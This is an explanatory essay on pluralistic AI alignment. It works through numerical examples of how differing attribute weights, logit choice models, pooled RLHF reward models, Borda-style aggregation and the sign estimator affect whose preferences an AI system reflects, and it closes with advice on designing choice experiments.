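# Modelling Differences in How People Weigh Shared Concepts in Pluralistic Alignment

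## What it means to weigh the same concepts differently

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the part of that effort that aims for systems that can reflect the differing values of many people. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out its three usual aims. An Overton pluralistic system gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question (the Overton window is the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable). A steerable system answers faithfully from a particular perspective when a user or developer asks for it. A distributional system gives each answer about as often as a reference population would.

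*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how much Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism differ, using a hypothetical question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the access they have now. An Overton answer covers all three positions. A steerable system told to put people with limited mobility first reasons coherently from that priority and can ignore the percentages. A distributional system must give the three positions in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 over many replies.

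Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that all three aims have weaknesses. Covering every view can create false balance. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives are available to users. Matching a population requires specifying that population, and it means repeating common opinions often, including harmful ones. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steering towards one user's values, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring subject, because predicting one person well doesn't show that a system represents the disagreement among many. This dispute matters in practice for anyone estimating values from choices, because personalisation needs good estimates for individuals, while the distributional aim needs a good estimate of how values vary across everybody.

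People who disagree often share the same values but rank them differently. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) builds on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic human values, in which people differ only in how they prioritize the 19. These priorities matter only when values conflict, which happens fairly often. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that 25% of the requests for personal advice put two values in tension.

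### Comments on a draft

Someone has written a draft and asks an AI system for comments. Two features of the reply matter: its candour (how plainly it names the draft's faults) and its reassurance (how far it encourages the writer). A feature of this kind, with a numerical score, is an *attribute*. The system has three possible answers, and their scores for candour and reassurance, in that order, are:

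- A, a frank list of faults with no comfort: (1, 0)
- B, a warm reply that passes over the faults: (0, 1)
- C, some of each: (0.5, 0.5)

A person's *weight* on an attribute is how much one more unit of it adds to that person's *utility*, and the utility of an answer is the weighted sum of its scores:

$$u = w_{\text{candour}} \times \text{candour} + w_{\text{reassurance}} \times \text{reassurance}$$

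Suppose 70% of people have weights (1, 2) and the other 30% have weights (4, 1). For a member of the majority, answer A is worth 1×1 + 2×0 = 1, answer B is worth 1×0 + 2×1 = 2, and answer C is worth 1×0.5 + 2×0.5 = 1.5. For a member of the minority, the three answers are worth 4, 1 and 2.5.

| | Weights | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (70%) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
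| Minority (30%) | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Both groups give positive weight to candour and reassurance, so everyone would prefer an answer with more of both. The groups differ in how they weigh one against the other. A unit of candour is worth half a unit of reassurance to the majority and four units to the minority.

This is less artificial than it may look. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) studied what people say when a friend asks how good a poem was. Participants knew the poem's true quality, from zero to three hearts, and picked one of eight phrases ranging from "terrible" to "amazing", four of them negated (such as "not bad"). Their model scores each phrase by a weighted sum of three goals (informing the listener, being kind, and making a good impression), minus a small penalty for longer phrases. It predicted people's choices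 accurately, and better than versions with fewer goals.

The parallel is inexact because Yoon and colleagues modelled the speaker, whereas the draft example concerns what people want to hear. They told participants to be informative, kind or both, and the fitted weights changed accordingly. So weights can depend as much on the situation as on the person, and someone who wants bluntness about a grant application may not want it about a wedding speech. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the same model to the replies of commercial chatbots in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They found that instructions to inform or to please shifted the weights in the expected directions, more sharply than in people.

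### Weights, meanings and beliefs

In the example, everybody agrees on the scores, so the disagreement comes only from the weights. Real disagreements over a set of comments can have other causes.

People may mean different things by the same word. If one reader thinks a candid reply names every fault and another thinks it only avoids false praise, a reply with little criticism and few compliments will seem evasive to the first and candid to the second, however much each cares about candour. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) describe a client who wants a poster to be more "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client has bold shapes and little text in mind, while the designer thinks of bright colours and cartoons. The paper's scheme lists differences in which attributes count, and in what values those attributes should take, separately from differences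 in importance. Variation in meaning seems to be normal. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) used people's ratings of how similar or apt various words were to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. They also found that people wrongly assume others share their own meaning. Anyone fitting weights from choices alone can therefore mistake a difference in meaning for a difference in weight.

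People may also disagree about the facts. Two teachers might both care only about how good the next draft will be, but one thinks blunt criticism is the fastest way to a good draft, while the other thinks it makes beginners give up. The first chooses A and the second chooses B, even though their values are identical. A good study of how beginners react to criticism might bring them to agree, but it would not change the mind of someone who simply cares more about candour.

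Philosophers disagree about how much moral disagreement comes down to facts. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the popular view that many false moral beliefs result from ignorance of non-moral facts. If that criticism holds, some moral disagreement would remain even if people agreed on the facts. Philosophers also disagree about what moral disagreement is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes one camp that sees it as a conflict of beliefs, which cannot both be true, and another that sees it as a clash of attitudes. A statistician can fit weights to people's choices without taking a side in this dispute, but whoever decides how to use those weights may find it harder to stay neutral.

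### What a weighted sum assumes

Adding up weighted scores relies on the strong assumption that a large enough gain on one attribute can always make up for a loss on another. For a minority member, answer A has a utility of 4. If it lost a quarter of a unit of candour, its utility would fall by 1, and adding one unit of reassurance would bring it back to 4 (4 × 0.75 + 1 × 1 = 4). Every pair of attributes has such a rate of exchange, and the rate stays the same however little of either is left.

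Some people refuse such trade-offs. A writer may hold that no amount of reassurance excuses a reply that conceals a fatal flaw. A very large weight on candour can imitate this refusal, up to a point. With weights of 100 on candour and 1 on reassurance, a full unit of reassurance makes up for only a hundredth of a unit of candour. But those weights also imply that the writer would give up a frank and reassuring reply, scoring (0.90, 1), for a slightly franker one with no reassurance, scoring (0.92, 0). Someone with a minimum standard of honesty would not want this, because they think reassurance should count once a reply meets that standard.

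C's scores lie halfway between those of A and B, so its utility lies halfway between theirs for any weights, and C can never be anyone's sole favourite among the three. The model therefore cannot represent people who like frankness best when it comes with some comfort, unless the modeller adds an attribute for the combination. Yoon and colleagues did something similar. In their model, the wishes to inform and to be kind do not produce a preference for indirect phrases such as "not bad" without a further wish to appear both honest and kind.

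### From utility to choice

People do not choose the same way every time, even between the same two options. Choice models allow for this by adding random noise to each option's utility and supposing that the person picks whichever total is higher. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, go through the standard derivation. If the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), then the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference in utility:

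$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

This is the *logit model*, also called the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options. The logistic function on the right turns any difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% for large positive differences and 0% for large negative ones. For the majority, the difference between A and B is 1 − 2 = −1, so the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + e) = 26.9%. For the minority, the difference is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives 95.3%. Members of the majority therefore choose the frank answer more than a quarter of the time, although they all value the warm one more, so a single choice is weak evidence of which group's weights produced it.

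Since the formula uses only differences between utilities, adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the choice probabilities. But doubling the majority's weights to (2, 4) lowers the chance of choosing A from 26.9% to 11.9%, and halving the original weights raises it to 37.8%. Reassurance still counts twice as much as candour in each case, but the *scale* changes. This is the overall size of a person's weights relative to the noise, and it determines how consistently the person chooses. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, show that people choose at random as the scale goes to zero and always take the best option as it grows without limit.

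It can help to write the relative weights separately from their overall scale, a single multiplier. Models of politeness often do this, as in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, where the weights on informing and on pleasing the listener are shares that add up to one. Written that way, the majority's weights are 3 × (1/3, 2/3) and the minority's are 5 × (0.8, 0.2), so the minority puts a larger share on candour and also has a larger multiplier. It is hard to tell from people's choices whether the larger multiplier comes from stronger feelings or from more consistent choosing, and few researchers study scale. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review of 28 choice experiments, found that 20 examined differences in preferences between people and one examined differences in scale.

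Those experiments mostly used three types of model that are common in the study of choice. In a *mixed logit*, the weights vary from person to person along a continuous distribution. In a *latent class model*, people belong to a few unobserved groups, each with its own weights, as in the draft example. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* estimates each person's weights together with the distribution of weights in the population, so other people's answers help estimate the weights of someone who answered only a few questions.

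### Reward models and RLHF

AI developers use the logit formula at very large scale, usually with none of these refinements. The standard procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, a language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers written by experts. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the logit formula. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

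The score in this procedure is also called a utility (Koyejo, *Human Preference Models*, Stanford lecture slides). In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe the typical reward as a weighted sum of a neural network's internal features, possibly thousands of them, none with a name such as candour or reassurance. Two answers differ on many of these features at once, so a choice between them does not show which feature decided it. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model propose a short list of named dimensions for each kind of choice, ten for moral dilemmas and ten for films, and then fitted each participant's weights on the common list. In experiments with about 450 people each, relying on the named dimensions improved the prediction of choices not yet used to fit the weights.

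Once a system has a person's weights, it can use them directly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiply a user's score for each of the 19 values by a rating of how relevant that value is to the request, then instruct the language model to serve the two values with the highest products. The replies matched users' value profiles better than replies from a model given the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, or from a model given the full profile in its prompt.

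An ordinary reward model cannot represent these differences, because its score depends only on the prompt and the answer. A vote for A from a majority member who happened to choose against type counts as much as a vote from a minority member who cares a great deal about candour. According to Koyejo, most machine learning applications pool people in this way. Sorensen and colleagues object that the practice fits an "average" preference and treats the variation between people as noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that when the people making the comparisons want different things, the logit formula not only describes how someone chooses but also becomes a rule for combining many people's wishes into one score, and that developers who adopt the formula have picked that rule whether or not they meant to.

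## What happens when one set of weights is fitted to everyone

Suppose a developer asks a very large number of people to choose between answers A and B, and fits one logit model to all their choices. Members of the majority choose A 26.9% of the time and members of the minority 95.3% of the time, so A's overall share is

$$0.7 \times 26.9\% + 0.3 \times 95.3\% = 47.4\%$$

The pooled model reproduces this share by giving A and B a utility difference of ln(0.474/0.526), or about −0.10, so it ranks B first. But the actual difference is −1 for 70% of people and +3 for the rest, an average of +0.2, which favours A. Collecting more choices would not correct the ranking, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

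Now let the minority care more and more, while the majority stays as it is:

| Minority's weights | Share choosing A | Pooled difference, A minus B | Average difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 47.4% | −0.10 | +0.2 |
| (8, 2) | 48.8% | −0.05 | +1.1 |
| (40, 10) | 48.8% | −0.05 | +8.3 |

The minority already chooses A almost every time. Even if it always did, A's share would reach only 48.8%, so B stays ahead however strongly the minority prefers A. A group that chooses B 73.1% of the time, as the majority does, outvotes everyone else once it makes up more than 68.4% of the population (0.5 ÷ 0.731). *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a general version of this example, in which mild approval from a little under 70% of users outweighs any amount of dislike from the rest.

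Average utility is a contestable target, and some people would rather give each person an equal say than add up strengths of feeling. But strength of feeling sometimes reflects how much a person has at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices therefore steers the chatbot away from the subject. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives poorer ones of information they need to pay for college.

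The training that follows can turn a narrow result into a lopsided one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher-reward answers. If a model starts out equally likely to give A and B, the pooled difference of 0.104 with β = 20 makes B about eight times as likely as A, even though the choices behind that difference split 53 to 47.

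### Why near-certain choosers count for less

With many different pairs of answers, the pooled model has to settle on a weight for each attribute. Aouad and colleagues work out what those weights are when the attribute differences between paired answers follow a Gaussian distribution (the ordinary bell curve). Write x for the list of attribute differences in a pair, w for one person's weights, ŵ for the pooled weights and σ for the logistic function. At the best fit, the model's predictions and people's actual choices agree on average after multiplication by each attribute difference:

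$$\mathbb{E}[x\,\sigma(\hat w\cdot x)] = \mathbb{E}[x\,\sigma(w\cdot x)]$$

Stein's lemma, a standard identity, says that for independent standard Gaussian x the average of x times a function equals the average slope of that function. The slope of σ(w·x) is p(1 − p)w, where p is the person's chance of choosing the first answer. Applying the lemma to both sides gives

$$\hat w \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[c(w)\,w\big], \qquad c(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(1-p)\big], \qquad p=\sigma(w\cdot x)$$

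The pooled weights therefore point in the same direction as a mean in which each person's weights count in proportion to c(w). p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and 0.01 when p is 99%. People with large weights face few choices with p near 50%, so their c(w) is small. Their choices would look almost the same if they cared twice as much, and those choices are the only evidence the logit fit has of how much they care.

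In the draft example, c(w) is 0.141 for the majority and 0.089 for the minority, so the pooled fit treats the minority as 21% of the population instead of 30%. This reverses the ranking: the true average weights are 1.9 for candour and 1.7 for reassurance, but the pooled fit puts about 9% more weight on reassurance than on candour. Each person's influence is also limited, because c(w) shrinks at nearly the same rate as their weights grow, and the length of c(w)w levels off at about 0.4. A minority member's weight vector is 84% longer than a majority member's, but their influence on the result is only 16% greater.

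The discounts cancel out under a condition that Aouad and colleagues identify and call stringent. Each person's departure from the average weights has one part along the average direction and another perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular part is symmetric around zero at every value of the part along the average direction, the pooled fit recovers the right direction. The condition fails, for example, when people who care more overall also tend to favour candour, as the minority does here.

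### The pooled fit as a voting rule

If a reward model can give each answer any score, rather than only a weighted sum of its attributes, the pooled fit is equivalent to a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's *Borda score* is the probability that a randomly drawn person chooses it over a randomly drawn rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues state the theorem for RLHF that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

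The proof takes a few lines. Let r(y) be the score of answer y, and suppose that people compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) leaves the likelihood unchanged, and this requires

$$\sum_{z} P(y \text{ over } z) \;=\; \sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

where both sums run over all the answers and a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie. The left side is y's Borda score times the number of answers. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and rises whenever r(y) rises. So a higher Borda score always goes with a higher fitted score.

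Among the three answers to the draft, the population narrowly prefers A to C and C to B, yet prefers B to A. C lies halfway between A and B, so the utility difference between A and C is half that between A and B: −0.5 for the majority and +1.5 for the minority. The majority therefore chooses A over C 37.8% of the time and the minority 81.8%, which averages 51.0% when weighted by group size. The same figures apply to C against B. The smaller utility differences make the minority's choices less certain, so the choice rates better reflect their stronger preferences.

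Averaged over their two rivals, B wins 50.8% of its comparisons, C 50.0% and A 49.2%, so the pooled reward ranks B first and A last. But suppose the developer had generated two more answers almost identical to C. A would then narrowly beat three rivals and lose to one, averaging 50.07%, while B would fall to 49.93%. A would rank first, although nobody's weights had changed. Halpern and colleagues call this a lack of robustness to clones and point out that language models produce near-duplicates all the time because they can phrase one answer in many ways. They describe a repair that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though it needs an agreed measure of how similar two answers are.

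Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if each person always chose the answer with the higher utility, an answer's Borda score would be its average percentile in people's private rankings. A percentile depends on how many answers a person likes less, but not on how much less they like them. This can be useful because it stops a few people with extreme preferences from dictating the result, but it does harm in the Pell Grant case. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical Borda winner as a compromise that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and they report the old complaint that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Annotators who understood the system could also get results they like better by misreporting their preferences.

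Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average behave like random noise, drawn independently for each answer from one well-behaved distribution. Disagreement about weights rarely meets this condition. In the draft example, the minority values A 2.1 more than the average person does and B 0.7 less, so the departures differ in size between answers and have opposite signs.

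Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effects of pooling in real reward models. They used a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful reply higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. Their alternative model estimates a spread of scores for each reply. Ranking replies by the low end of that spread reduced the figure to 13.4%, with little change in accuracy on harmless prompts. The annotators in this experiment disagreed because they had different instructions, not different values, but in both cases the reward model's data doesn't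 show which standard an annotator used.

### Ranking an answer below one that everyone likes less

When each answer can be scored independently, the pooled fit at least respects unanimity, meaning that if everybody prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score. Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they use a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, and the guarantee can then fail. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. In its counterexample, which has six answers and two groups of voters, everyone prefers one particular answer to another, but the best-fitting reward ranks the two the other way round. The result covers the logit loss and a broad family of similar losses, and it holds even if the developer knows every voter's complete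 ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, offer a simpler case that shows the mechanism with a single voter. Here is a version with numbers. Someone with weights of 0.5 on candour and 1 on reassurance compares three new answers, with these scores for candour and reassurance:

- D: (1.1, 0), worth 0.55
- E: (0.1, 0), worth 0.05
- F: (0, 0.1), worth 0.10

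This person always prefers D to F and F to E. If we fit a weighted sum to those choices and require the pair of weights to have length 1, the best fit is about (1.00, 0.06), which puts E above F. D differs from both E and F by at least one unit of candour, so a large weight on candour makes two of the three choices very probable. E and F are so alike that ordering them correctly would improve the fit only slightly, and it would leave less of the fixed length for the candour weight, which improves the fit more.

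Ordinary reward models have no such rule about length, but disagreement between people can have a similar effect. When people split over a pair, a large gap between the two scores makes the choices of those who preferred the lower-scored option look very improbable, which sharply increases the loss. The fit therefore has what Hollender and Kraiczy call a limited "budget" of score differences, and uses it on long or common comparisons. A comparison on which everybody agrees can get too little of this budget if it is short and points in an unusual direction.

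They also show that the problem can still arise with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. In the polynomial construction, two-thirds of the voters look only at the first attribute and one-third only at the second. In most of the answers, a gain in the first attribute comes with a larger loss in the second, so the answers that win most often score low on the second. The fitted reward ends up falling as both attributes rise. In terms of the draft example, a model trained on people who care about either candour or reassurance could penalise an answer for having slightly more of both.

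No one knows how often this happens in practice. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and all these cases rely on carefully placed answers. Large groups also rarely agree completely, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result mainly to systems where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For weighted-sum rewards, they recover unanimity under suitable assumptions when the comparisons all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, so a developer might reduce the risk by choosing the comparisons well. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead imposes each unanimous preference as a constraint and lets an answer's score depart from the weighted sum where necessary.

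### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the pooled data and changes only the loss. For each recorded choice, let m be the fitted utility of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The logit loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})$$

which depends on the size of m, so the fit tries to match how often people choose each answer. The *sign estimator* replaces this with a loss of 1 if m is negative and 0 if it is positive. In other words, it looks for the weights that put the chosen answer first as often as possible, and it pays no attention to the size of the gap.

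This recovers the direction of the population's average weights if people's weights are spread symmetrically around that average. Symmetry here means that for every person whose weights depart from the average by some amount, there is another who departs by the same amount in the opposite direction. Take two such people and a pair of answers. Let a be the difference in utility under the average weights, and let the first person's difference be a + e and the second's a − e. Together they favour the first answer if

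$$\sigma(a+e)+\sigma(a-e) > 1$$

Since 1 − σ(a − e) equals σ(e − a), this is the same as σ(a + e) > σ(e − a), which holds exactly when a is positive. Each mirrored pair of people therefore leans towards the answer with the higher average utility, so the whole population does too. Weights that match the majority's preference on every pair of answers must then point in the same direction as the average weights, provided the comparisons are varied enough to rule out other directions.

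Suppose half the people give candour a weight of 2 and reassurance a weight of −1, while the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 for candour and 0 for reassurance. On Gaussian comparisons, the ordinary pooled fit gives reassurance 23% of the weight it gives candour, because it underweights the first half, who choose more consistently. The sign estimator correctly gives reassurance no weight.

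The method finds the direction of the average weights but not their length, so it can rank answers but can't predict how often people will choose each one. Its error is guaranteed to shrink only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as much data. The new loss is also hard to minimise, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no slope to guide training. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve and make it steeper as training goes on.

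For their main experiment, they simulated a population so that they would know its true average weights. They took 200 personas from a collection of "digital twins", each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a summary of each persona and recorded the probability that it would prefer the first answer. From these probabilities they estimated each persona's weights on 2,880 internal features of another language model, and they treated the average of the 200 sets as the true average weights. They then generated individual choices from the personas and fitted both methods to the pooled choices.

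With 200,000 choices, the ordinary fit pointed about 63 degrees away from the true average and the sign estimator about 41 degrees away. The ordinary fit ranked about 12% of answer pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. Exaggerating the differences between personas made both methods less accurate and widened the gap, to 18% against 11% in the most extreme version.

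The 8% figure is probably the better guide to practical performance. If attribute differences pointed equally in every direction, an error of 41 degrees would put 23% of pairs in the wrong order. The observed share is much lower, which suggests that most of the error lies in combinations of features on which real answers rarely differ. The symmetry assumption did not hold exactly in the simulation, so the improvement doesn't depend on perfect symmetry. But one language model played all 200 people, and its personas may disagree less than 200 real people would, or in different ways. On average, two personas' chances of preferring an answer differed by only 10 percentage points. Aouad and colleagues also report that, on real human feedback, the method predicted choices better than the standard method and several methods that model groups of users. Predicting choices is easier to test on real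 people than recovering their average weights, because nobody knows the true average.

The draft example is harder for the sign estimator. It ranks B above A, even though A has the higher average utility, because 52.6% of people choose B over A and that ranking matches more of their choices. It does the same if people compare A, B and C in all three pairs equally often. Over Gaussian comparisons, the ratio of its weight on reassurance to its weight on candour is 1.11. The ratio is 1.09 for the ordinary pooled fit and 0.89 for the true average, so the sign estimator does slightly worse here than the method it is meant to replace.

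This happens because the population's weights are not symmetric around their average. The mirror image of the minority's weights (4, 1) around the average (1.9, 1.7) is (−0.2, 2.4), and nobody has those weights. Two groups of unequal size are never symmetric, so the proof does not cover a small group with strong feelings facing a large group with mild ones, which is the case that first made pooling look worrying. No other loss could recover the average in every such case, because populations with different average utilities can produce identical shares of choices. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues therefore also use the time each person takes to choose, and show that this makes the average recoverable under a standard model of decision-making.

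## Choosing the attributes and the questions

Giving different people different weights removes the need for a symmetric population, but it requires data in which every answer has a score on every attribute and people with different weights answer the questions differently.

The scores in the draft example were given, but in a real study researchers have to decide what a unit of candour is, preferably by defining both ends of the scale in terms a reader can check. A score of 0 could mean that a reply names none of the faults a careful editor would find, and 1 that it names them all plainly. People could still dispute this scale, since a reply that names only the fatal flaw would score near 0. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that attributes can contain other attributes, as typography contains font, size and spacing. A researcher might split candour into how many faults a reply names and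 how plainly it names them. People agree more easily on narrow attributes, but each one adds another weight to estimate.

Researchers or other experts can set the scores themselves by preparing answers that sit at chosen points on a dimension. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) did this for a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, the researchers prepared one answer at each end of a value dimension and a balanced one. On the dimension from traditional to secular-rational values, the traditional answer scored 0, the balanced one 0.5 and the secular-rational one 1.

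A language model can score existing answers. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of two answers better fitted a given value. It matched the labels on their prepared answers 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers, it matched the labels 86% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values, and 78% for survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

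Errors of this size would shrink the differences a study is meant to measure. Suppose the answers in each pair differ only by one unit of candour, and the judge labels the wrong answer as more candid in 20% of pairs. People with a candour weight of 1 choose the more candid answer 73.1% of the time. But they choose the one *labelled* more candid only 0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 26.9% = 63.9% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.57. People with a weight of 4 appear to have a weight of 1.32, so a true ratio of 4 to 1 looks like 2.3 to 1.

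### Telling weights from meanings

A score from a researcher or a language model is the same for everyone, but two readers may see different amounts of candour in the same reply. Suppose a lenient reader and a strict one both give reassurance a weight of 2. The lenient reader gives candour a weight of 1 and sees a full unit of it in answer A. The strict reader gives candour a weight of 4 but sees only 0.25 units in A, because she finds a list of faults evasive unless it comes with an overall verdict. Candour therefore adds 1 × 1 = 1 to A's utility for the lenient reader and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for the strict one. Both value A at 1 and B at 2, so both choose A 26.9% of the time. If the strict reader sees a quarter of the scored candour in every answer, no number of choices will show that their candour weights differ, because the choices depend only on the weight multiplied by the candour each reader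 sees.

The difference matters as soon as the system can write something new. Suppose it adds to A the verdict that the draft isn't ready to send. The strict reader now sees a full unit of candour, values the answer at 4 and chooses it over B 88.1% of the time, while the lenient reader still chooses it 26.9% of the time. A system that had attributed the strict reader's earlier choices to a low weight on candour would keep sending that reader warm replies.

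Separate ratings can tell the two readers apart. The researcher asks each person how candid and how reassuring each answer is, as well as which answer they prefer, and then uses that person's own ratings as the scores. The questions also need to go beyond A, B and C, which all trade candour for reassurance at the same rate and so reveal only the difference between the two weights. Add G, a mildly warm reply that passes over the faults, with scores of (0, 0.5). Both readers value G at 1, so they choose A over G half the time. Their choices therefore imply a utility difference of −1 between A and B and 0 between A and G. With the common scores, this gives

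$$w_{\text{candour}} - w_{\text{reassurance}} = -1, \qquad w_{\text{candour}} - 0.5\,w_{\text{reassurance}} = 0$$

and the solution is (1, 2). With the strict reader's own ratings, the equations become

$$0.25\,w_{\text{candour}} - w_{\text{reassurance}} = -1, \qquad 0.25\,w_{\text{candour}} - 0.5\,w_{\text{reassurance}} = 0$$

and the solution is (4, 2). The choices are identical, and only the ratings reveal the strict reader's larger weight.

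Ratings can also mislead, because the strict reader may simply give everything low marks. A researcher can check this by having everybody rate a few extreme answers, including one that names every fault and ends with a blunt verdict. If the strict reader gives that answer a low rating too, the cause is probably a habit of marking low rather than a different idea of candour. People may also rate an answer highly on everything because they like it, so it is safer to collect the ratings before the choices.

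People's direct ratings of how much each attribute matters to them may be a poor guide to how they weigh attributes when choosing. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100 before talking to any chatbot. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, which shows little about what anyone would give up for them. After each conversation, participants also rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice of model. These ratings correlated only weakly with the importance they had stated at the start, though Kirk and colleagues caution that features of the conversations or the task may explain the gap.

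An unscored attribute can also make people appear to weigh the scored ones differently. Suppose each extra unit of candour comes with one extra unit of length. Two people share the weights (1, 2), but one of them also loses a unit of utility for each unit of length, and so values A at 1 − 1 = 0. A model that omits length would give this person a candour weight of 0, although their true weight is 1. In general, when length rises in step with candour, the fitted candour weight is the true weight plus the product of the length weight and the extra length per unit of candour.

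Scoring length alone would not solve this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that nobody can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and that strong correlations greatly increase the data needed. The study therefore also needs short frank replies and long warm ones. Kirk and colleagues told their chatbots to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings. In their data, surface features including length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in people's ratings, so much of the rest could come from attributes that nobody has named.

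Prompts can cause the same problem when people write their own. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them, while other users ask simpler questions and never see such answers. A model fitted to everyone's choices could predict that people in general like jargon. Assigning prompts at random breaks the link between who is judging and what they judge. Weights can still differ between tasks, so a study of comments on drafts should cover several kinds of draft.

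### Designing the questions

Economists and health researchers deal with many of these problems through *choice experiments*, surveys in which people choose between invented options whose attributes the researchers control. The number of possible options grows quickly with each added attribute. *Development of a discrete choice experiment*, a study of what nursing students want from employers, uses six attributes with two levels and three with three levels. That makes 2⁶ × 3³ = 1,728 possible jobs, so the researchers had to select a small share of them.

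*Rural job preferences of graduate class medical students in Ethiopia* lists four aims for choosing the questions. Each level of an attribute should appear equally often (*level balance*), and equally often with each level of every other attribute (*orthogonality*). The two options in a question should rarely share a level (*minimum overlap*) and should be about equally attractive (*utility balance*).

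An orthogonal design varies attributes independently, so that frank replies, for example, are not always long. *Prioritizing strategies for comprehensive liver cancer control in Asia* achieved this for eleven health strategies with only twelve questions. Each question split the strategies between two plans, so choosing one plan meant giving up every strategy in the other. Across the questions, no strategy's placement correlated with any other's.

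Questions should also involve trade-offs. Everyone who gives positive weight to both candour and reassurance values a reply that scores (1, 0.5) on them above one that scores (0.5, 0), so a choice between the two replies shows almost nothing about how people weigh one attribute against the other. Researchers use such questions to test whether people are answering rationally. *Understanding community health worker incentive preferences in Uganda* added one to its twelve ordinary questions for this purpose.

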